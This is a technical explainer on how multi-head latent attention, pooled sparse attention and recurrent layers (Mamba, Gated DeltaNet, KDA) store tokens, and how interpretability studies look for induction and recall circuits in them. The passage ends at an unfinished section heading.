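Gemma 4 shows that a 5:1 mix of sliding-window and full-attention layers can retrieve much better than Gemma 3 did. On a test with eight similar needles in 128,000 tokens, Google DeepMind reports a score of 66.4 for Gemma 4 31B and 13.5 for Gemma 3 27B. Both models have ten full-attention layers and a 1,024-token window, so the number of full-attention layers alone cannot explain Gemma 3's low score. The cause of the improvement is unclear because Gemma 4 also has different position encoding, different training and a mode in which it reasons before answering.

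## Multi-head latent attention and the heads that share its compressed memory

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), heads can attend to every earlier token, unlike in sliding-window layers. But all the heads in a layer share one short vector per token, which limits how much information they can get from each token. DeepSeek introduced MLA in DeepSeek-V2 and kept it in DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot uses it for the full-attention layers of its Kimi Linear hybrid.

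### From one shared vector to many keys and values

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the equations, which come from DeepSeek-V2. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j, and h for one of the layer's 128 heads. The numbers on the right are widths:

```
c_j    = D x_j                  shared vector, one for all heads         512
k_j,h  = U_K,h c_j              content key of head h                    128
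v_j,h  = U_V,h c_j              value of head h                          128
r_j    = rotate(W_R x_j, j)     position key, one for all heads           64
```

The matrix D compresses the token, and the matrices U_K,h and U_V,h expand the result into a separate key and value for each head. The position key comes directly from the residual stream, without compression. "Rotate" stands for RoPE.

Each head also has two queries, a content query q_i,h of width 128 and a position query p_i,h of width 64. The layer rotates the position query in the same way. It computes both queries from a separate compressed vector, which saves memory in training but does not affect the cache.

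The separate position key exists for the sake of speed. A head's content match can be rearranged so that the expansion happens on the query side:

```
q_i,h · k_j,h  =  q_i,h · (U_K,h c_j)  =  (U_K,hᵀ q_i,h) · c_j
```

The model can therefore transform the current query once and compare it directly with every stored c_j, without building the old keys. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* why ordinary RoPE would prevent this. It would put a rotation between the query and U_K,h that changes with the distance between tokens, so no single matrix could absorb it. DeepSeek left the content keys unrotated and put the rotation in a small extra key.

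### Cache size per token

The model has to store only c_j and r_j. With DeepSeek-V2's dimensions, each layer stores this much per token:

```
ordinary attention:   2 × 128 heads × 128  =  32,768 numbers
MLA:                  512 + 64             =     576 numbers

576 / 32,768 = 1.76%
```

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) gives the same percentage. At two bytes per number, one layer's cache for 131,072 tokens shrinks from 8 GiB to 144 MiB. An ordinary head stores 256 numbers per token, so 128 MLA heads together need about as much memory as 2.25 ordinary heads.

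### Content and position in one attention score

Joining the two kinds of query and key gives head h the score

```
s_ij = ( q_i,h · k_j,h  +  p_i,h · r_j ) / √(128 + 64)
           content            position
```

The softmax then works as usual. Each head has its own attention pattern, so researchers can compute prefix-matching and retrieval scores as they would for an ordinary transformer.

A previous-token head would probably use the position term, because it has to attend to the token one step back, whatever that token is. If the position keys have a component that is nearly the same for every token, the head can learn a position query whose match with that component peaks at a distance of one. Sharing the key across heads is not much of an obstacle, because another head with a different query can peak at a distance of five.

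An induction head should depend mostly on the content term. At the second "fox" in "fox lamp tide fox", its query has to match the information, written at "lamp" by a previous-token head, that "fox" came before. That match should be equally strong 30 or 3,000 tokens later, and the content term suits this because it has no rotation, so distance does not weaken it.

These are expectations, and the two labels are only approximate. The position key is computed from the token's residual stream, so it can carry content too, and its slowest-turning pairs barely change over short distances. The content key can carry any positional information that earlier layers wrote into the stream. The alternative induction circuit in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes on a position instead of a token's identity, might well use the position term for matching. Removing each term separately while the model runs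 on repeated random tokens would show which one a given head depends on.

The separation may also affect quality. DeepSeek reported that MLA outperformed ordinary attention, which Wang and Kantarcioglu find surprising because MLA compresses its keys and values. They suspect that the separate position key explains the result, but they note that DeepSeek published no ablation of it.

### What happens to weight-based circuit analysis

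Under MLA, each head still has a query-key product and an output-value product, but the two now share a factor:

| | Ordinary head | MLA head h |
|---|---|---|
| Where it attends, by content | W_Qᵀ W_K | D_Qᵀ U_Q,hᵀ U_K,h D |
| Where it attends, by position | part of the same product, with RoPE | a separate product that skips D |
| What it writes | W_O W_V | W_O,h U_V,h D |

(D_Q and U_Q,h compress and expand the queries. The model also rescales c_j before expanding it, so the products with D are exact only up to a scale factor for each token.)

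This compression limits a single head very little, because its keys are only 128 numbers wide and it can learn to read any 128 directions of the 512-dimensional vector. It constrains the layer as a whole, since all 32,768 key and value coordinates depend on the same 512 numbers. If a previous-token head writes "fox" into the residual stream in a direction that D discards, no head in that layer can find it through the content term. In an ordinary layer, each head has its own W_K, so one head can read a direction that another ignores.

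One vector at "lamp" has to hold the information the induction circuit needs for both the key and the value, as in the full-attention layers of the larger Gemma 4 models.

Because the heads in an MLA layer share the factor D, a researcher can check whether an earlier head's output can reach the layer's content keys by multiplying that output by D, instead of checking 128 separate matrices. But sharing D also weakens the usual evidence that one head feeds another, which is that the second head reads the directions the first one writes. If one head in an MLA layer reads a direction, the others at least have access to it, so a large overlap is less informative. The fair baseline for that overlap is the other heads in the same layer, not a random matrix.

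Activation patching needs similar care, because replacing c_j in the cache changes the keys and values of all the layer's heads at once. To test one head, a researcher has to expand c_j first and then replace only that head's key or value. Many inference programs fold U_K,h into the query and never compute those keys, so the researcher may have to rewrite that step before patching them.

### Five induction heads in layer 12

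In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter MLA model to see how the compression affects known heads. The model has 24 layers with eight heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional shared vector. They trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and ran all their analyses on the fine-tuned version.

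S and colleagues scored all 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens each. Five heads qualified as induction heads, with scores from 0.19 to 0.25, and all five were in layer 12. Previous-token heads were much clearer, with top scores of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95. They place these heads mainly in layers 1 to 5, although the second-highest scorer is in layer 10. All of them come before the induction heads, as the standard circuit requires.

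S and colleagues contrast this with ordinary transformers, where Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in several layers. S and colleagues hypothesise that the induction heads tend to form in a single layer because heads in the same layer compute their keys and values from a shared compressed vector.

The clustering is unlikely to be due to chance, because five heads picked at random from the 192 would all share a layer less than one time in a million. The evidence for the explanation is much weaker, for several reasons.

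- There is no matched control. S and colleagues did not train an ordinary-attention model of the same size on the same data. Olsson and colleagues studied different models, and in their small attention-only ones the induction heads were in the last layer, so ordinary attention can concentrate them too.
- There is one model and one random seed. Another training run might spread the heads over three layers.
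- The test text was ordinary stories, which repeat names and stock expressions, so a head might score well for attending to a character's name. The scores are also not comparable with the 0.94 of Gemma 2's best induction head, which comes from random tokens.
- The scores measure only attention. Nobody checked whether the five heads copy the token they attend to, or ablated them to see whether predictions got worse.

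The proposed mechanism also has to explain why the heads would share a layer. Each layer has its own D, and the mark left by a previous-token head stays in the residual stream, so layers 13 and 14 could read it as well as layer 12 can. One possible reason is that room in the shared vector is limited. Once a layer has set aside some of that room for previous-token marks, several of its heads can use it, whereas a second layer would have to set aside room in its own vector.

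But S and colleagues' measurements suggest that there was plenty of room. On average, 59 of the 128 dimensions accounted for 99% of the squared singular values of D, and layers 7, 11 and 15 used the most. This gives the scarcity hypothesis no support, but it doesn't rule it out, since a direction with a small weight can still carry something important.

A decent test would train MLA and ordinary models in pairs, with several seeds, then use long repeated random sequences to compare how their induction heads are spread across layers. For now, the safest reading is that a small MLA model can form previous-token heads and heads that look like induction heads, in the usual order.

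### One position key or eight

The model's heads may also share less than DeepSeek's do. DeepSeek computes one position key per token for all heads. In S and colleagues' equations, the position key and its matrix both have a head index, which would give each of the eight heads its own position key.

The paper reports an 81% saving in cache size, which matches neither one position key shared by all heads nor a separate key for each head. An ordinary model with eight heads of width 64 stores 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. One shared position key of width 16 would reduce that to 144, a saving of 86%, while eight separate keys would reduce it to 256, a saving of 75%. The head index on the position key could be a notation error, and the released code should show whether the key is shared.

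If each head really does have its own positional key, the strong previous-token heads had more freedom than DeepSeek's heads in the positional term of the attention score, which they would be expected to use. The induction result would be less affected, because both designs derive content keys and values from one shared vector.

### What the shared vector retains

S and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from an internal vector. They compared the shared vector with the full residual stream, using 12,800 token positions. At layer 12 the probes were right this often:

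| Property | Shared vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech (7 classes) | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the passage (16 bins) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

They conclude that the shared vector holds content and discards position, as the design intends. This is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. They describe 21.7% as barely above chance, but chance is 6.25%, so the probe was right about three and a half times as often as guessing would be. The residual stream reached only 37.2%, which suggests that there was little absolute position to discard. The character result is hard to interpret because most tokens in a story do not refer to a character, so a probe that always answered "no" might also score well.

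The loss of token identity matters more for induction, because an induction head has to copy the exact token. This loss varied a lot with depth. Probes on the shared vector reached 93.5% of the accuracy of probes on the residual stream in layer 0, 76% in layer 12, 35% in layer 20 and 84% in the last layer. None of the five probes tested for the identity of the *previous* token, which an induction head also needs. A probe for that at layers 11, 12 and 13 would show whether layer 12 is unusual in preserving it.

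In the last experiment, S and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of early tokens and measured how much the shared vector changed in each layer, weighted by how much the model's prediction worsened. Layer 15 scored highest, and layer 12 scored only half as high. They stress that this is a correlation, since they never restored the clean vectors to see whether the prediction recovered.

The paper also lists as limits its single seed, missing control, narrow test domain and reliance on linear probes, and it warns against treating layers 12 and 15 as properties of MLA. Its model is about 2,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V2 and more than 5,800 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The paper presents the work as a first data point, and it does not show how the heads of a production MLA model are arranged.

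### MLA inside Kimi Linear

Kimi Linear combines seven MLA layers with 20 recurrent layers called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the pattern is three KDA layers and then one MLA layer, with an extra MLA layer at the end. Every MLA layer therefore has at least three recurrent layers before it.

The two savings multiply. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) confirms that each of these MLA layers stores 576 numbers per token, the same as DeepSeek-V2's. Seven such layers store 4,032 numbers per token, compared with 15,552 if all 27 layers used MLA. This is a 74% reduction, in line with the "up to 75%" that *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports.

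Zhang and colleagues also trained a full-MLA model with the same recipe, and the hybrid outperformed it on all the tasks they evaluated. The pair would be useful for studying heads because the recurrent layers are the main difference between the two models. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether the hybrid's seven MLA layers contain the heads that the full-MLA model spreads across 27 layers.

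Kimi Linear removes position encoding from its MLA layers (NoPE), which affects the expected circuit. *FG²-GDN* (2026), which copies this choice in hybrids of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, explains that without RoPE in the MLA layers, the recurrent layers become the only source of positional information. The MLA layers can still keep the separate 64-number key. *Chimera* (2026), a visual diffusion model with the same mix of layers, keeps this key but leaves it unrotated.

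Without the rotation, both terms of the score compare content. The key that used to carry position now carries a small amount of additional content, which bypasses the compression and is shared by all heads. As in Muse Glimmer, a previous-token head in a full-attention layer would have to rely mainly on traces of position left by the other layers, here the KDA layers. If the equations are a good guide, a KDA layer does the previous-token step and an MLA head does the matching, which would split the circuit across layer types.

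Moonshot scaled the design up in *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a million-token context. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, again with no position encoding. SGLang, which develops software for running models, puts Kimi K3's cache at 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used MLA.

K3's MLA layers also have an output gate that can suppress a head's output when it isn't useful, so the head doesn't have to attend to the first token instead. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which such a gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. According to the paper, Moonshot's report on K3 gives benchmark scores but no such measurements, so it is unknown whether K3's heads behave this way at a million tokens.

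The successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, no longer uses plain MLA. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a learned indexer selects up to 2,048 token positions for each query, and the 24 former MLA layers attend only to those. An induction head in one of these layers can match a distant "lamp" only if the indexer has selected that token's position.

### Pooled entries in DeepSeek-V4

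DeepSeek moved away from plain MLA too. MLA compresses each token separately, whereas *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that also pool neighbouring tokens into one entry. There are two kinds:

- Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) makes one entry for every four tokens. An indexer then selects 512 entries for each query in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) makes one entry for every 128 tokens, and each query attends to all of them.

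V4-Flash starts with two sliding-window layers and then alternates between CSA and HCA layers. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers. V4-Pro has 61 layers and starts with two HCA layers instead. Every CSA and HCA layer also attends to the last 128 tokens individually, so previous-token heads can work normally in either.

Ignoring that fixed window, the storage per token in one layer is:

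| Layer | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 128 heads of width 128 | 32,768 |
| MLA | 576 |
| CSA (a quarter of a 512-number entry and of a 128-number index key) | 160 |
| HCA (1/128 of a 512-number entry) | 4 |

An entry is a weighted average of its tokens, with separate weights for each of its 512 coordinates, so one coordinate can come mostly from the first token and another mostly from the third. All heads use the same entry as both key and value, so they differ only in their queries and in how they use what they read.

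In the earlier example, "fox" is at position 1,000, "lamp" is at 1,001, and "fox" returns at 4,000. "Lamp" is then outside the 128-token window, so a head can reach it only through a pooled entry. In an HCA layer, that entry averages 128 tokens and has four numbers for each, which is hardly enough to recover an exact word. CSA has 128 numbers per token, so copying is more plausible there. But the indexer first has to pick the right entry from about 1,000 candidates at this length, or about 250,000 in a text of a million tokens.

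CSA might do the previous-token step by itself. Each entry draws on its own four tokens and the four before them, so any two neighbouring tokens share at least one entry. A head could match "fox" in that entry and read "lamp" from it, provided the pooling preserves their order. This would resemble Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key models. The design suggests this possibility, but an experiment would have to show whether the trained model uses it.

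The standard measurements also need to change. The usual retrieval score requires an attention weight for each token, but distant tokens in DeepSeek-V4 don't have individual weights. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) notes, for a different purpose, that the cache is no longer a collection of independent per-token entries. A researcher could credit a head for attending to the right entry, but would also have to check that it extracts the right token from that entry.

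What a head writes also depends on the distance between the query and the entry it reads. Each entry is both key and value, so applying RoPE to its last 64 coordinates rotates the value too. DeepSeek rotates the head's output back by the query's position, which leaves a rotation that depends on that distance. No single fixed matrix describes what the head writes for those coordinates, so where a head attends can be cleanly separated from what it copies only for the other 448.

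The design is still changing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers. The first two use sliding windows, and the other 38 use a revised form of CSA with varying compression ratios.

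## How state-space and linear-attention layers store and look up tokens

MLA and pooled entries reduce what a layer stores for each token, but the total still grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer stores the same amount however long the text is. It keeps no list of earlier tokens to attend to, so findings about attention heads cannot apply to it literally. Yet models made only of recurrent layers can repeat an earlier phrase or recall a fact, and researchers now know a good deal about how small models do this.

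### One state, several ways to update it

Write S_i for the recurrent state of one head after token i. It is a matrix with d rows and d columns. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, put three common designs into one notation. All three read the state in the same way, and they differ mainly in how they update it:

```
read-out (all three):   o_i = S_i q_i

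Lightning Attention:    S_i = γ S_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ
Mamba-2:                S_i = γ_i S_(i−1) + v_i k_iᵀ
Gated DeltaNet:         S_i = α_i S_(i−1) (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) + β_i v_i k_iᵀ
```

The layer computes the query, key and value from the current token's residual stream, much as attention does. The product v_i k_iᵀ is a d-by-d matrix that stores one association. Multiplying it by a query q gives v_i (k_i · q), the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. With d = 128, the state has 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary attention head of the same width caches for 64 tokens.

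Lightning Attention uses a constant decay γ for each head. If γ is 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 100 further tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000, whatever those tokens are. Mamba-2 instead computes γ_i from the current token. It can keep γ_i close to 1 through a passage of filler to preserve older content, and lower it towards 0 when that content no longer matters.

Gated DeltaNet also corrects the state before adding to it. Without the decay, *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) writes this delta rule as

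```
S_i = S_(i−1) + β_i (v_i − S_(i−1) k_i) k_iᵀ
```

The term in brackets is the new value minus the value the state currently returns for that key, and the layer corrects a fraction β_i of this error. This update is one step of gradient descent on ½|v_i − S k_i|², so the layer in effect trains a small linear model as it processes the sequence.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the recurrent layer in Kimi Linear, keeps the delta rule but replaces the single decay α_i with a separate one for each key channel, as *KDA+* (2026) explains. In the notation above, with a_i for the list of decays:

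```
S_i = S_(i−1) Diag(a_i) (I − β_i k_i k_iᵀ) + β_i v_i k_iᵀ
```

One head can then forget some kinds of content quickly and hold on to others.

### Two overlapping keys

Suppose a text pairs "fox" with "lamp" and later "wolf" with "tide", and the layer gives the two animals similar keys:

```
fox:    key (1, 0)        value for "lamp" (1, 0)
wolf:   key (0.6, 0.8)    value for "tide" (0, 1)
```

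Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. Leave out decay and set β to 1. After both pairs, the two rules give these states:

```
plain addition:   [ 1.0   0.0 ]      delta rule:   [ 0.64  −0.48 ]
                  [ 0.6   0.8 ]                    [ 0.60   0.80 ]
```

| Query | Right answer | Plain addition returns | Delta rule returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | (1, 0) | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0.6) |
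| wolf | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |

With plain addition, each answer includes 60% of the other pair's value, because the keys overlap by 0.6. *Gated Slot Attention-2* calls this interference, and it gets worse as the state fills up.

The delta rule keeps the newest pair accurate but weakens older pairs with similar keys. When "wolf" arrives, the state already returns (0.6, 0) for its key, so the layer writes (−0.6, 1) instead of (0, 1), and the answer for "wolf" is exact. The answer for "fox" still contains 0.6 of "tide", but its "lamp" component has shrunk to 0.64, so "lamp" is now only slightly ahead.

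If "fox" appears again with a new value, the overlap is 1. A lookup then returns the sum of the old and new values under plain addition, but only the new value under the delta rule with β = 1. Returning only the new value is useful when a program reassigns a variable, but not when a later question is about the first value. An attention layer caches both entries, so it doesn't have to add the values together or overwrite the first one.

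### Token-to-token weights in Mamba-2

Substituting the Mamba-2 update into itself, one token after another, gives

```
S_i  = Σ L_ij v_j k_jᵀ, over j ≤ i      L_ij = γ_i γ_(i−1) … γ_(j+1),  L_ii = 1
o_i  = Σ W_ij v_j, over j ≤ i           W_ij = L_ij (q_i · k_j)
```

Dao and Gu (2024) derived this form in *Transformers are SSMs*, which introduced Mamba-2. They note that, unlike ordinary attention, it has no softmax and includes a factor, L_ij, that acts as a position encoding that depends on the text. The layer can generate text without computing W_ij, but a researcher can calculate W_ij from recorded queries, keys and decays and treat it as an effective attention weight.

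With scores of 4, 1 and 1, softmax attention gives the best match about 91% of the weight. Mamba-2 without decay uses the scores as they are, so the best match gets only 67%. To single out one token, the layer needs keys that barely overlap. The scores are dot products, so they can also be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the token's value.

This affects the usual head scores to different degrees:

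| Score | Use on effective weights |
|---|---|
| Previous-token and prefix-matching scores | Need rescaling, because a weight has no upper limit and its size depends on the scale of the queries and keys |
| Retrieval score | Still computable, but the tester has to decide whether a large negative weight counts as the strongest |
| Contribution to the answer's logit | Needs little change, because it keeps both the sign and the scale |

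Dividing each absolute weight by the sum of absolute weights over all tokens would put the first kind of score back between 0 and 1. But if a layer gives weights of +5 and −5 to two tokens with nearly identical values, their contributions nearly cancel in the output, while both tokens would still get high rescaled scores. The logit-contribution score that Gema and colleagues used on Gemma 3 avoids this problem because it multiplies each weight by the effect of the token's value on the answer. Mamba layers also multiply the read-out by a gate, so a researcher has to fix the gate at its recorded value before computing this score.

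For Gated DeltaNet the same unrolling gives a longer product:

```
W_ij = β_j k_jᵀ A_(j+1) … A_i q_i,    with A_m = α_m (I − β_m k_m k_mᵀ)
```

Every token between j and i can now change how strongly position i reads position j, so the weight depends on more than the two tokens it connects. In the example, a "fox" query reads the "fox" entry with weight 0.64 instead of 1 because "wolf" came in between.

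### Induction with a convolution and a state

The read-out cannot do induction without a previous-token step, and neither can a single attention head on raw tokens. Mamba, the state-space model that preceded Mamba-2, provides this step with a short convolution, a learned weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. Each layer applies the convolution before computing keys, values and queries, so the vector at "lamp" can also contain information about "fox".

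Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out the smallest circuit of this kind. They stripped a Mamba layer of its gates, nonlinearities and decay, which leaves linear attention behind a convolution. The circuit has three steps:

1. The convolution turns position i into a pair made of the previous token and the current one.
2. The layer uses the previous token as the key and the current token as the value, and adds their product to the state.
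3. At a later position, the current token serves as the query, and the state returns the value stored under the matching key.

Given "fox lamp tide fox", the state accumulates fox→lamp, lamp→tide and tide→fox, and the final "fox" retrieves "lamp". One layer is enough because the convolution replaces the previous-token head. The smeared-key transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained also avoided the need for a previous-token head in this way.

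Koren and colleagues prove that this circuit recalls perfectly when the state has one dimension for every token in the vocabulary. A practical model has to use shorter vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, so every other stored pair adds a little noise to the answer.

To see if trained models use the circuit, the researchers decoded the state. Its raw numbers had no visible structure, but multiplying them by the model's input and output projections produced a table with a row and a column for each vocabulary token, and that table closely matched the pairs in the prompt. This is direct evidence that the models store pairs, though they were small and trained only on recall.

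### The first studies of trained Mamba models

Two studies from 2024 looked for known transformer circuits in Mamba models trained on ordinary text. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. They first used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features that are each active on few tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with its own over a million tokens of web text.

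| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two sets of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore reduced the similarity between the models' features only slightly more than changing the seed did. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and two models can represent the same things while computing them differently. The second part of the study is more directly relevant to attention heads.

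There they used path patching on random sequences of the form A B … A, after which the model should predict B. They made 128 sequences for each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens.

- Replacing the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had a smaller effect. At distances of 64 and 128, layer 12 had a larger effect than layer 20, with a drop of about 2.
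- Among the inputs to layer 17's state, only the one at the token *after* B mattered much. Replacing it lowered the logit by 9 to 17.
- That input comes from the convolution. Changing what the convolution received from A lowered the logit by 8 to 11, and changing what it received from B lowered it by 9 to 15.

Layer 17 joins A and B in its convolution and writes the pair to its state, then looks it up at the second A. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. They could not explain why Mamba-130M writes the pair one token after B, when the minimal circuit would write it at B.

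Because of this delay, the standard induction score, applied to effective weights, would probably miss one of the clearest induction mechanisms in the model. The score measures the weight on B, the token that followed the earlier copy, but layer 17 makes the relevant write one position later.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a harder form of the name task from GPT-2 small. In their prompts, three friends go somewhere, two of them give a present, and the model has to name the third friend as the recipient. Mamba-370M did so about 96% of the time, and most of the evidence pointed to layer 39 of its 48 layers.

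They swapped in layer inputs from prompts with different names, and swapping the inputs to layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Then they blocked all layers from moving prompt-specific information between tokens and unblocked them one at a time until accuracy recovered to about 90%. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of unblocked layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of them. Patching separate parts of layer 39's convolution showed that it moves each name one position forward, the same delay that Wang, Ge and colleagues found in the smaller model.

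Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the model's answer by editing layer 39's state inputs. They averaged these inputs for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well in the fourth and fifth positions, where names appear for the second time.

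Some earlier layer must therefore mark second mentions, since layer 39's convolution reaches only two tokens back in practice. (Its fourth weight is always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code.) GPT-2 small also has heads that detect repeated names, so the overall method may be similar. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found a bottleneck and a way to edit it, but they did not trace how earlier layers mark second mentions or how later layers decode the answer, so their account is much less complete than the 26-head account of GPT-2 small.

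### Which architectures attach the key to the value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used one causal method to test the mechanism across architectures in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall, where the correct answer to a prompt such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is "3". Each prompt had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They varied model width from 16 to 256 and tried a range of learning rates for each design.

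The test corrupts the relevant key, here the first C, so that the model can no longer answer. It then restores the original activation at one token, between the first layer and the second, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

```
attribution = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_original − p_corrupted)
```

The position that restores the answer depends on what the first layer has done. If the value token "3" restores it, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, as a previous-token head does. If the final C restores it, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If the first C restores it, the second layer must do the whole lookup.

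| Architecture | Best accuracy | Where restoring the activation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | value token |
| Based (linear attention with short convolutions) | 99.06% | value token |
| Mamba | 91.25% | final query token |
| H3 and Hyena (earlier alternatives to attention) | fail the task | query token, or a mix of query and key |

Arora and colleagues call the first pattern induction and the second direct retrieval. Based has a recurrent form and still does induction, so whether a model is recurrent doesn't determine which pattern it uses. The mechanism can't be inferred from accuracy either, since Mamba comes fairly close to the other two with a different mechanism.

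They repeated the test on a task in which the related tokens form a tree and need not be neighbours. The split between architectures stayed much the same. In one setting with a small vocabulary, Mamba reached 92.19% and attention 80.94%. The related tokens can be too far apart for a four-token convolution to join, so Koren and colleagues' circuit does not fully explain how Mamba does this task.

Much of the apparent conflict between Arora and colleagues and Wang, Ge and colleagues, who found induction in Mamba, comes from where each team looked. Arora and colleagues intervened at the inputs and outputs of whole layers and of their main parts, and note that they could not intervene on components inside Mamba's mixing layer. A Mamba layer that joins "fox" and "lamp" in its convolution, stores the pair and answers the query would leave no trace at "lamp" between layers, so their test would classify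 this as direct retrieval. Path patching inside layer 17 does detect the join.

### How necessary the convolution is

Arora and colleagues also tested Mamba with shorter convolutions. Accuracy jumped when the width rose from one token to two, the smallest width that includes the previous token. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task. Hyena also has a short convolution but still fails, so a short convolution alone is not enough.

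Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, dispute that the convolution is necessary. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier comparisons could easily miss. With careful tuning, a one-layer Mamba solved the task even without its convolution. A one-layer transformer did no better than guessing until they gave it a convolution. Mamba's loss fell smoothly, without the sudden drop that accompanies induction heads in transformers, but this is weak evidence about the algorithm it learned. If the convolution supplies the previous token from the start, there may be no two-step circuit whose parts have to form together.

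Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tried to separate the ingredients. They built one-layer models of about 29,000 parameters, all with 1,024 numbers of state, and switched one component at a time. With 32 pairs to recall, average accuracy was:

| Update rule | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 (one decay for the whole head) | 0.151 | 0.592 |
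| RWKV-7, another recurrent design, with its delta term off (one decay per channel) | 0.390 | 0.958 |
| RWKV-7 with its delta term on | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |

Picking one of the prompt's values at random would score about 0.07. The convolution made the largest difference in every row, and once it was present the delta term added only 0.034. (The Mamba-2 row is from a simplified implementation. The official code, with tuning, reached 0.955.)

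Tuning the learning rate raised the score of Gated DeltaNet without a convolution from 0.518 to 0.870, which partly supports Okpekpe and Orvieto. Mamba-2 without a convolution still scored 0.172 or below after the same tuning. The difference may be because the delta rule and per-channel decay both let a token change, channel by channel, what the previous token wrote. That would leave some trace of the pair in the state, while a single decay factor could leave very little. This explanation fits the order of the scores in the middle column, but Boesch and Wee did not test it.

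In hybrids, it matters whether the recurrent layers include a short convolution, perhaps more than which update rule they use. A layer with a short convolution can do the previous-token step itself, and a search of attention heads would not find that step.

### Recurrent channels as a counterpart to induction heads

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ablated channels in Mamba because it has no induction heads. Their prompts repeat one anchor token many times, with random tokens in between, and end with the anchor. A model that does induction should favour the tokens that followed the anchor earlier. All seven models they tested did so. Four were transformers, and the others were Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma 9B (which also has sliding-window layers).

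In the transformers, they ranked heads by induction score and ablated the top 1, 10, 50 and 100. This lowered the probability of those tokens more than ablating random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons. In the recurrent models, they ranked each channel of the recurrent layers by its activation multiplied by the gradient of the right token's log probability. They then zeroed the top channels and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. The table gives the fall in the recall signal, where a negative number means a rise:

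| Model | Channels removed | Top-ranked | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 1% | 67.8% | −91.7% |
| | 5% | 98.4% | 6.2% |
| | 10% | 94.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 1% | 11.2% | 35.7% |
| | 5% | 92.6% | 11.0% |
| | 10% | 90.4% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma 9B | 1% | −17.2% | 9.6% |
| | 5% | 68.2% | 43.2% |
| | 10% | 96.9% | 58.9% |

At 5%, the difference is large in both Mamba models and moderate in RecurrentGemma. At 1%, the results are erratic, and at 10% even random removal does a lot of damage. In a second test, where two tokens together identified which of five earlier passages to recall, removing 5% of the channels cut the signal by 64% in Mamba, while removing random channels cut it by 27%.

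Recall seems to depend on a small share of the channels, but the comparison with induction heads is looser than it looks. An induction score measures what a head attends to, so finding that recall drops when high-scoring heads are ablated adds new information. The channel score already estimates how much each channel affects the right answer, so ablating the top channels mainly confirms that estimate. It does not show whether the channels join pairs, store them, read them out or just pass the answer on. Bajaj and colleagues describe the channels as functionally analogous to induction heads and do not claim a one-to-one equivalence.

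### How much a fixed-size state can hold

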